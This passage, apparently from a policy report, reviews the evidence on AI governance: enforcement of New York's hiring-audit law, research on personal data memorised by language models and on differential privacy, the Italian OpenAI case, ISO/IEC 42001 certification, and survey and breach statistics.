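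An auditor's independence doesn't help much if the auditor can't get the data. Local Law 144 puts duties on employers, but vendors often hold the records. One auditor called vendors one of the biggest obstacles to compliance, and others said confidentiality agreements had blocked access.

Gerchick and colleagues also criticise how auditors and vendors describe the results. One auditor said that tools had "passed" various standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. An employer or applicant who sees only the word "passed" would naturally assume that someone had shown the tool to be fair.

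### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department that enforces the law had checked the audits posted by 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

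Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

Nobody has confirmed the 17 potential violations, and several may concern the same company. The larger weakness is that the department took the 32 companies it checked from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies with published audits. These companies had at least tried to comply. The department's review could not have caught an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

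The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, but the complaints system barely worked. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public information line, and 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even a well-run system might receive few complaints, because the department asks people for the tool's name and type, and an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know that the employer used a tool at all.

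The department replied that limited resources led it to focus on complaints and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though its own review was poor evidence for that second claim. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the department could do so and rarely did.

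### What the city has done since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and consult the city's technology office. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. If it keeps to these decisions, it will scrutinize employers that publish an audit more closely, but those that publish nothing will still face a fairly low risk of enforcement.

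The department has since become more aggressive about enforcement in general. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with more staff, more money and an enforcement-minded commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes cases including a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees, and a settlement of more than $5 million over delivery workers' pay. In October the city also proposed a rule on AI, but it concerns customer-service chatbots, according to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026).

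None of these actions involves a biased or unaudited hiring tool. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they wrote in 2025. In August 2026, the department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explained which failures people can report, but it still offered the 2023 rule and guide and listed no cases. The department may be investigating employers without announcing it, but employers deciding whether to comply have no public example of the consequences of breaking the law.

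### Has hiring changed?

Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't know whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. Later work has not settled this. Gerchick and colleagues could match 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with reports from 2024, but some of the pairs appeared to use data from the same period. Without version numbers, nobody could tell whether a change in a ratio came from a better tool or from different applicants.

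The law has probably had some effects that the published audits don't show. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients who got bad results first insisted that they must have supplied the wrong data, then came to accept the problem. Some auditors then offered advice on reducing the bias, and clients who followed it may have improved their tools without telling the public. But these are auditors' accounts of their own usefulness, and they include no figures on who got hired.

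Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some other employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. One employer in the Cornell study used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fair the recruiters who took over were, and the law doesn't require audits of those recruiters.

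A study of outcomes could compare jobs based in the city with similar jobs in New Jersey, before and after July 2023. If the average impact ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.84 in the city and from 0.78 to 0.82 in New Jersey, the law might account for 0.02 of the city's rise. The real effect could be very hard to detect. If one employer in 20 uses a covered tool and the law raises the ratio by 0.10 at each one, the average across all employers rises by only 0.005. A company that fixes its software for New York may also use the new version in New Jersey, which would hide the improvement. Researchers could measure the effect much better if they knew which employers used the tools, but the law doesn't require employers to tell the city.

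New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. The study will help with this question only if it also looks at applicants, because people whom a tool rejected never became employees.

### What Colorado and California change

Colorado has addressed the loophole that lets New York's employers exempt themselves. Rules the state adopted in November 2026 presume that a score influenced a decision if the reviewer saw it. Under that presumption, the New York employer that reduced its software's weight from 40% to 37.5% would gain nothing by it. However, like New York's law, Colorado's replacement law doesn't itself require an employer to remove a gap between groups.

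California's 2026 laws on independent AI auditors address who audits the tools. New York's experience suggests that such laws will achieve more if auditors can also get data from vendors and someone is required to act on their findings. There is no evidence on outcomes from California or Colorado yet, because California's laws are too recent to have affected many audits and Colorado's law hasn't taken effect.

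## Data protection tested by extraction, enforcement and conflict with bias checks

New York's law at least leads some employers to publish figures that outsiders can examine. Data protection rules lead to little such disclosure, so most evidence on whether personal data are safe in AI models comes from researchers who try to extract the data. Extraction is only one of three harms that people tend to group together as privacy problems, and each needs its own controls.

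| Harm | Example | Controls that address it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces personal data from its training | A chatbot gives out a patient's phone number | Removing data before training, differential privacy, output filters, unlearning |
| The service around the model exposes data | One user sees another user's conversations | Access controls, software testing, short retention periods |
| The model makes a false statement about someone | A chatbot invents a fraud conviction for an accountant | Accuracy tests, correction requests, blocking the statement |

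A control for one harm may do nothing about another. Deleting the accountant's records from the training data wouldn't stop the model from inventing a criminal conviction, and a service can still mix up its users' accounts even if its model has memorised none of its training data.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Memorisation means that a model retains training data in a form that someone can recover. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, and they sometimes store a passage almost word for word. To test for this, researchers usually give a model part of a document from its training data and check whether it produces the rest exactly.

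Early tests recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages, some rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Later tests found that larger models memorise more, that repeated text is more at risk, and that safeguards on commercial chatbots don't reliably prevent recovery. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences.

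In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) checked by hand 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

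Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, gave the same large Pythia model 32 attempts to reproduce the email address or phone number in each of 500 documents. To exclude strings that the model produces in any context, Maricato counted a document only if the model did not also produce its address or number after unrelated text. The model reproduced the correct address or number for 83 documents, or 16.6%. The rate was 35.8% for computer code and similar files and 12.1% for ordinary prose. The test assumes that someone already has the text around the address or number, so the results don't mean that a sixth of the people in the training data are at risk from any curious user.

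A model can also produce the right text without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, another open model, on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on similar passages from articles written after its training ended. With 10 tokens (words or parts of words) missing, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones. It could only have predicted the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was probably ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens missing, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%. This kind of comparison is important for email addresses and phone numbers because they are short, although an unusual address is harder to predict than the end of a sentence.

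Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most reported leaks of personal data are guesses. They tested older multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers, nearly always when the preceding text already contained most of the answer. That text might include the person's name, or a fax number one digit different from the phone number. When the researchers excluded such cases, recovery fell almost to zero.

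Maricato's check can't distinguish a memorised address from one that the model worked out from the person's name, because replacing the preceding text with unrelated text also removes the name. Luo and colleagues' method can miss memorised addresses because it excludes any address that closely resembles its owner's name, as many work addresses do. The true rate for Pythia's email addresses therefore probably lies below Maricato's figure but well above zero.

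Other evidence suggests that some of the memorisation is real. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) recovered an average of 374 genuine email addresses from 5,000 outputs of GPT-J-6B, an open model, using prompts that named nobody. The researchers counted only addresses they found in the training data, since a model can easily invent plausible ones. However, GPT-J and Pythia are several years old, and outsiders can't run the same check on most commercial models because the developers don't disclose the training data.

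### Removing duplicates and personal details

Models memorise repeated text more often, so developers commonly remove duplicate documents before training. Maricato compared the standard version of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters to a version trained on data without near-duplicates. The version trained without near-duplicates reproduced the address or number for 14.0% of the documents and the standard version for 12.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

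This is weak evidence against removing duplicates in general, because the test was too small to detect a reduction of a few percentage points. The developers also gave both versions the same amount of training, so the second version went through its smaller collection about one and a half times, which may have offset some of the benefit. But removing duplicate documents can miss a phone number that appears in a hundred otherwise different ones. Repetition may also matter less when an organisation fine-tunes a finished model on its own records. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared was a poor predictor of whether the model memorised it.

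Developers can instead remove personal details from the training data. Subramani and colleagues built software for this and ran it on Pythia's training data. It flagged 16.4 million suspected email addresses, of which they estimated, from a sample checked by hand, that about 12.6 million (77%) were real. Only an estimated 22% of the suspected US phone numbers without a country code were real. Deleting everything flagged in that category would remove more than three harmless strings, such as part numbers, for each real phone number. The researchers checked only what the software had flagged, so they couldn't say how much it missed. Names, diagnoses and accounts of someone's divorce would be even harder to find, because they have no standard format.

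Removing one person's details from a model's training data can also expose other people's. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that removing particular email addresses and retraining the model made it possible to recover some other addresses that the researchers could not recover before. The paper also found that adding more personal data put the data already there at higher risk, which on its own would favour removing as much as possible.

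### Filters, unlearning and deletion requests

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. Maricato didn't test one, but considers a filter with a list of known sensitive strings a reasonable defence, because memorised text often comes out word for word and is easy to match. Changing how randomly the model chooses its words made little difference to how much memorised text could be recovered. An exact-match filter would still miss a phone number that the model writes with different spacing. The company must also keep a list of the data it wants to protect, and it can't make people who download an open model use the filter.

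Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data after training. The most thorough method is retraining the model without that data, which is expensive and, as the removed email addresses showed, can expose somebody else. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model to behave as if it had not been trained on the data. Their results are hard to verify because a model can retain text that testers fail to recover. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, yet someone with 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* also found that details which were unrecoverable at one stage of training became recoverable after the model was trained on similar examples. A company therefore can't confirm a deletion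 just by asking the model a few questions and failing to recover the data.

This is a practical problem for the GDPR's right to erasure. A company can delete someone's record from its database and still operate a model that learned from it. Opting out of training is simpler to honour, but it keeps data out of future models only. No study appears to have measured how often either request takes effect in a commercial model. A regulator could test opt-outs by creating accounts with unique invented details and opting out a random half of them. If the next model reproduced details from both halves equally often, the opt-out would not be working.

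### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the only one of these technical controls that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much one record can change what a model or statistic reveals. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a result. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

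P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit. At zero, the record would make no difference, and larger values allow it more influence. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

A survey about benefit fraud can meet this definition with two coin flips. Each person flips a coin in secret and answers truthfully if it shows heads. If it shows tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who have committed fraud then have a 75% chance of answering "yes", and everyone else has a 25% chance. Each answer is three times as likely from one group as from the other, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. No single answer proves whether that person committed fraud, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people who did. If 40% of people answer "yes", the true share *s*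 satisfies 0.25 + 0.5*s* = 0.40, so it is 30%.

Developers apply the same idea during training. At each step, the software calculates how each training example would change the model, caps the size of that change, adds up the changes and mixes in random noise. The noise will probably hide a detail that appears only once, but not a pattern that appears in thousands of examples.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, on the data mixture behind its Gemma 2 models. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ about one in nine billion. If we ignore δ, someone who thought a certain passage had a 50% chance of being in the training data could become at most 88% sure by examining the model. With ε = 8, which some researchers use, that limit would be 99.97%. These are worst cases, and a real attacker would usually learn less.

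The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, not a person. If someone's address appears in three sequences, the limits add up to ε = 6 and the 88% rises to 99.8%. This can happen even if the address appears in only one document, because Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

In practice, the protection seems to have worked well. Google tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. However, the protection made the model much less capable. The table compares VaultGemma with a similar-sized Gemma model trained without differential privacy and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The first three rows are Google's scores on standard tests. The last two, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially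 Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), show the percentage of claims in encyclopedia articles written by the models that the original Wikipedia articles supported.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible next sentence (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
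| Supported claims, science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Supported claims, articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

The science result is striking because GPT-2 cannot have seen those articles, which all date from after 2020, while VaultGemma probably trained on them. A control against the first harm may therefore increase the third. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise makes the model less certain about each next word, so wrong words get more of the probability. They didn't test statements about named people, but personal facts may be especially prone to such errors because most people appear in few documents.

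Fine-tuning had a smaller effect with differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on new articles, including some about AI products that it had never encountered. Without differential privacy, Wikipedia supported 37.7% of the model's claims about AI, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The figure for the original model, which had not seen the articles, was 32.9%. The model therefore learned nothing measurable about these topics at ε = 8, even though a privacy limit of ε = 8 is formally quite loose.

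In a separate experiment, the small GPT-2 model learned none of the invented facts at ε = 13 or below, even after 900 repetitions. VaultGemma evidently learned many facts under a stricter limit, probably because its training combined about half a million sequences at each step, which reduced the effect of the noise. An organisation with a few thousand patient records doesn't have enough data to do the same.

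### Whether impact assessments change designs

Developers can choose among these controls most easily before they build a system. The GDPR therefore requires a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing begins. In it, the developer describes the planned processing, considers whether it needs the data and decides how to reduce the risks.

No study appears to have measured how often these assessments change a design. Amsterdam carried one out for Smart Check, but the best-documented change to the model's inputs, removing age, came after a council of benefit recipients objected. Researchers could ask developers for dated versions of their designs and compare those from before and after the assessment.

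Authorities can more easily check whether an assessment exists and when the company wrote it. The date matters because an assessment written after launch can't have influenced the design that people first used. In July 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed a €158,000 fine on the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report, the authority found that the company had prepared its assessment late, and also faulted its privacy notices, age checks and safeguards for children.

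### The Italian case against OpenAI

The Garante's best-known AI case began with a data exposure in the ChatGPT service rather than the model. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other users' conversations on 20 March 2023. Gupta (2024), in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, reports that about 440 Italian users were affected. Differential privacy would not have protected them, because the titles came from live accounts.

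Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April, after the company supplied information and offered to cooperate, and ordered measures including a public information campaign. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million. It concluded that the company had failed to report the breach to the regulator and had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before training began. It also objected to OpenAI's privacy notices, its lack of age checks and its failure to run the campaign. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the fine that December.

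After OpenAI's challenge, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, including the fine, on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was not the right authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority recognised its subsidiary in Ireland as one in February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings.

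The Garante argued that it could still punish violations already complete by then, but the court disagreed. It relied on an opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, that a pending case must move to the new lead authority if there is no final decision yet. The court also noted that other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

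The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI owes nothing under the annulled decision, and no appeal appears to have been made public. Irish scrutiny continues, according to Gupta's entry, last checked in July 2026. The original reasoning is now harder to consult because the Garante removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

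The temporary ban achieved more than the fine. It secured OpenAI's cooperation within 12 days, while the fine took about 20 months to impose and was then overturned. National authorities can still use temporary measures, since the court listed urgent action to protect people's rights as an exception to the one-stop shop. The Garante could probably fine Character.AI's owner because that company had no EU establishment. Its faults included being late to appoint an EU representative, a duty that applies to companies without an EU establishment. This evidence doesn't show whether enforcement reduced the personal data in any model. The Garante could have investigated that by requiring memorisation tests before and after OpenAI's changes.

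### Bias checks need the data that privacy law restricts

The ethnicity data that an employer needs for a bias check are special category data under the GDPR, as are data on health, religion and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies. Data on sex and age are not special category data, but an organisation still needs a legal basis to use them and can't freely pass them to an outside auditor.

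The journalists who examined Smart Check ran into this limit. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the GDPR barred the city from sharing records of how the model had scored real applicants. The journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the records and returned only totals. The journalists believe this was the first arrangement of its kind. It let them choose the tests without seeing anyone's file, but they had to trust the officials to use complete records and return the true results. An independent observer could have checked both.

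The reviewer of Meta's housing ads had less control, since it could only use the totals that Meta supplied. Those totals were also imprecise. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta estimated each ad's eligible audience from a sample, with a target of 6,000 users. Its counts of who saw each ad also contained noise added for privacy, which matters most for ads with few impressions. If the noise shifted 10 impressions from women to men, the measured gap could change by 3.3 percentage points for an ad with 300 impressions but only 0.1 points for one with 10,000. An error of 3.3 points could easily put an ad on the wrong side of a 5% limit.

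Differential privacy might even create bias. It limits what a model can learn from a few records, so the model may become less accurate for a small ethnic group than for a large one. An organisation that adopts it should therefore compare accuracy between groups afterwards, which again requires knowing who belongs to which group.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, included an exception that allowed developers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers had to show that other data, such as anonymised or synthetic records, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete them after correcting the bias and record why they needed them. The Digital Omnibus has since widened this exception. The European Commission had proposed extending it to organisations that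 only use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category, while keeping the safeguards.

A wider exception should help an employer that bought its hiring software and wants to test it on its own applicants. But it doesn't require applicants to state their ethnicity, and many of New York's audits lacked that data for large numbers of people. The safeguard against sharing also makes it hard to give the records to an outside auditor. The employer could follow Amsterdam's example and run the auditor's tests itself, provided someone independent checks which records it uses.

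## Certified firms, company surveys and breach statistics

A management system is supposed to keep all of these controls working together, so if it works, organisations that have one should cause less harm. No published study appears to have linked ISO/IEC 42001 certification to incidents, complaints or any other measure of harm.

Bureau Veritas and BSI, which both sell certification, claim that it has benefits. Bureau Veritas' *ISO 42001:2023* promises "fewer operational incidents", and BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists advantages such as stronger risk management but gives no figures on outcomes. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed method for scoring the risks of AI systems, cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that found benefits after organisations adopted the standard. These included resilience, reputation and customer trust, though greater trust does not show that a firm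 treats people more fairly.

To measure the effect of certification on harm, researchers would need to know when each firm obtained its certificate, find similar firms without one, and use an outcome that the firms don't report themselves. Self-reported outcomes can mislead because a management system makes a firm look for problems. A newly certified employer might log 20 faults in its hiring software where it used to log five, only because it is now looking for them. Discrimination claims and complaints to regulators would avoid some of this distortion. Researchers could also send invented applications to certified and uncertified employers and compare how each group treats them. Kline, Rose and Walters used invented applications to study large US companies.

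Suppose 8% of uncertified firms have an incident in a given year and certification halves that rate. A study comparing certified and uncertified firms would need about 550 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. BSI reports that more than 100 organisations are working with it towards certification. Other certifiers have clients too, but the standard is only three years old, so few firms can have been certified for long.

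### What certification did for workplace safety

Older standards have better evidence because they have been in use longer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security. The best evidence on harm, though, concerns OHSAS 18001, an occupational safety standard that formed the basis for ISO 45001. Like those standards, it required firms to put procedures in place, but it did not require them to reach a particular injury rate.

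In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined safety certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

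An invented example shows why the method matters. Suppose a group of factories has 5.0 injuries per 100 workers in the year before certification and 3.6 some years later, a fall of 28%. Over the same period, the rate at similar uncertified factories falls from 5.0 to 4.5. The certified factories would probably have reached 4.5 without the certificate, so the estimated effect of certification is the difference between 4.5 and 3.6, a reduction of 20%. If the average uncertified factory has 5.4 injuries per 100 workers, a researcher who skipped the matching would find that certified factories had 33% fewer, and would wrongly attribute the whole gap to certification when some of it existed beforehand.

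Viswanathan and colleagues also found this kind of selection. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. This helps a company choosing a supplier, because a certificate points to a safer workplace whatever the reason. A government considering compulsory certification can count only on the 20%, and perhaps less, because firms forced to certify may put in less effort.

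Some of the 20% could still reflect selection, because matching accounts only for characteristics that researchers can measure. If a factory hires a manager who cares about safety, and the manager replaces dangerous machines and applies for a certificate, the method will attribute the drop in injuries from the new machines to the certificate. Employers also report the injury figures in the government survey from their own records, although the survey's definitions are the same for everyone.

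Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed US manufacturers and found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability all improved significantly after certification. The gains were larger at firms with more complex and interdependent operations. In Iran, by contrast, only one of three certified companies clearly became safer. Across six companies there, there were no fewer injuries in certified years, though six companies are too few to rule out an effect of 20%.

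The quality standard had much less effect on safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* compared adopters of ISO 9001 with matched firms in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. The adopters' injury rates declined slightly, but their total injury costs did not. This is unsurprising, since ISO 9001 is about the quality of products and services. A management system probably helps most with whatever the organisation using it is trying to improve. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own targets, so an employer that mainly wants its hiring software to be fast and accurate may see little change in fairness.

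The adopters in California were also far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. Better management may explain some of this, but healthy firms are also more likely to have the time and money for certification. A study of ISO/IEC 42001 would have the same problem, because the firms that certify first may be those that already take AI risks seriously.

### Certificates without the practice

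Firms can also adopt a standard's paperwork and carry on working as before, which management researchers call symbolic adoption. The 20% reduction in injuries is an average over all certified workplaces, so it could reflect a cut of about 20% at every workplace, or a cut of about 40% at half of them and no change at the rest.

Symbolic adoption makes sense for a firm when outsiders reward the certificate itself. In an online experiment with 202 participants, *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors’ Responses* found that people reacted less negatively to a company's data breach if it held an information security certificate from an independent body. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined how such certificates affect shareholders. Both papers deal with how investors see a firm, which doesn't show whether certified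 firms have fewer breaches.

A student thesis by Pandey comes closer to answering that question by comparing certified and uncertified organisations in 40 major data breaches. But all of these organisations had a breach, so the comparison can't show whether certification makes a breach less likely. The best-known statistics on AI governance have the same flaw.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

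Some of the safety evidence should also apply to AI certification, which is voluntary too. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes the same cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting that the older standards use. If regular checks and clear responsibilities led factories to fix hazards they had been ignoring, they could also lead an employer to fix problems in software it has never tested.

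However, an injury on a factory floor is hard to miss, often has a known remedy and costs the factory money. An applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software will probably never find out, and the company using the software may lose nothing, so it lacks the factory's financial reason to make its system work.

Remedies for AI are also less dependable than physical safeguards such as machine guards, which usually keep working from month to month. In the résumé experiments, adding one instruction brought back a racial gap that had disappeared. An auditor who visits once a year could easily miss a change like that. The 20% reduction in injuries is therefore a reason to study AI certification, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of certifying AI.

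### More policies, less work on fairness

Surveys show what firms say they are doing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey of business leaders, conducted with the consulting firm McKinsey in 2024 and 2025. The share of firms without any responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. In 2025, 36% named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their decisions, though being influenced by a standard is much easier than passing an audit against it.

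Over the same period, fewer firms reported working on fairness, explainability and privacy:

| Risk | Considered relevant, 2024 | Considered relevant, 2025 | Actively mitigated, 2024 | Actively mitigated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 46% | 44% |
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |

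Some of the new policies may be symbolic, but the increase in work on inaccuracy suggests that many are not. Firms may be concentrating on the risks that hurt them directly, such as wrong chatbot answers that annoy paying customers, more than on unfair rejections, which mostly hurt applicants. The two-point drop for privacy is small enough to ignore, and if the survey reached different firms in the two years, that could explain some of the other changes.

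A quarter of firms said in 2025 that their policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, up from 17% the year before. But in the same survey, only 8% of firms reported having had an incident in 2024, and another 3% didn't know whether they had, so at most about 11% could have had fewer incidents in 2025 than in 2024. Respondents may have been thinking of earlier years, or of minor faults that the survey's definition of an incident excludes, but many of the 25% were probably giving an impression rather than counting incidents.

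The share of firms reporting an incident was again 8% in 2025. Among those firms, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their response excellent fell from 28% to 18%. These figures don't show that the new policies failed, because the firms are a small part of the sample and a firm that starts looking for incidents will find more of them.

### Why breach statistics can't show that policies work

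IBM's 2026 study of data breaches cannot show whether AI governance prevents breaches, because all 602 organisations in its sample had suffered one. Of these organisations, 68% had no AI governance policy in place. Of those with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for their AI, such as limits on which staff can use a model. IBM's announcement, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), describes the sample but gives neither percentage.

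The 68% combines 35% that had no policy with 33% that were still developing one, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a detailed reading of the full study. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026), a proposal for automated AI controls, describes the whole 68% as having "no AI governance policy at all", nearly double the correct 35%.

Even the correct figure can't show whether policies help, because it leaves out organisations that weren't breached. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms suffer a breach, and of those 100, 68 have no policy and 32 have one. The table shows three possibilities for the other 900.

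| Unbreached firms without a policy | Breach rate without a policy | Breach rate with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 360 of 900 (40%) | 68 of 428 (15.9%) | 32 of 572 (5.6%) |
| 612 of 900 (68%) | 68 of 680 (10.0%) | 32 of 320 (10.0%) |
| 810 of 900 (90%) | 68 of 878 (7.7%) | 32 of 122 (26.2%) |

In the first row, firms with a policy have about a third of the breach rate of firms without one. In the second, the two rates are the same, and in the third, firms with a policy have a much higher rate. The 68% is the same in all three rows. Knowing which row is right still wouldn't establish cause and effect, since large companies may be more likely both to write policies and to attract hackers.

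The 92% is somewhat more informative because the study allows a rough comparison within its sample. About 21% of the 602 organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application. Across the whole sample, 40% used access controls on AI models and data, and about 60% did not. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* also reports the 40% figure. If the 92% and 40% figures use the same definition of access controls, about 32% of the organisations without them had an AI-related breach, compared with about 4% of those with them.

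This large difference probably exaggerates the effect of access controls, though it makes sense that they would prevent unauthorised access. The 92% refers to "proper" controls and the 40% to any controls at all, so an organisation with weak controls could count as lacking them in one figure and having them in the other. A firm is also more likely to judge its controls inadequate after a break-in. The comparison still covers only breached organisations, so it leaves out any firms whose access controls prevented a breach altogether.

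For the 2025 edition, IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) reported that 97% of the organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls. Each year's study uses a different set of breached organisations, so neither the drop to 92% nor the rise in AI-related breaches from 13% to 21% is evidence of a trend.

The same caution applies to ComplexDiscovery's finding that five of the six governance controls measured in both years became less common. For example, strict approval processes for new AI systems fell from 45% to 38%, and staff training on AI risks fell from 36% to 30%. Only adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, became more common. The share of organisations with a finished policy fell from 37% to 32%. This does not necessarily contradict the McKinsey survey, because the share with no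 policy at all also fell, from 41% to 35%. Both sources suggest that fewer firms have nothing in place, and IBM's figures suggest that many of the rest have only a draft.

Every organisation in IBM's study had a breach, so the study can compare the costs of breaches. Those that managed identities and access well had costs about $226,000 (4.5%) below the average of $4.99 million. ComplexDiscovery notes that the study considers each factor separately and doesn't establish causes. The sample also isn't random, the costs are estimates, and IBM sells the kind of security products that the results favour.

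Security incidents involving "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without the organisation's approval, affected 43% of the sample, up from 20%. Only 29% regularly checked for such tools. This matters for any management system because an organisation can't assess the risks of a chatbot it doesn't know its staff are using, and a certificate covers only the activities the organisation has included in its scope.

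### What the count of AI incidents measures

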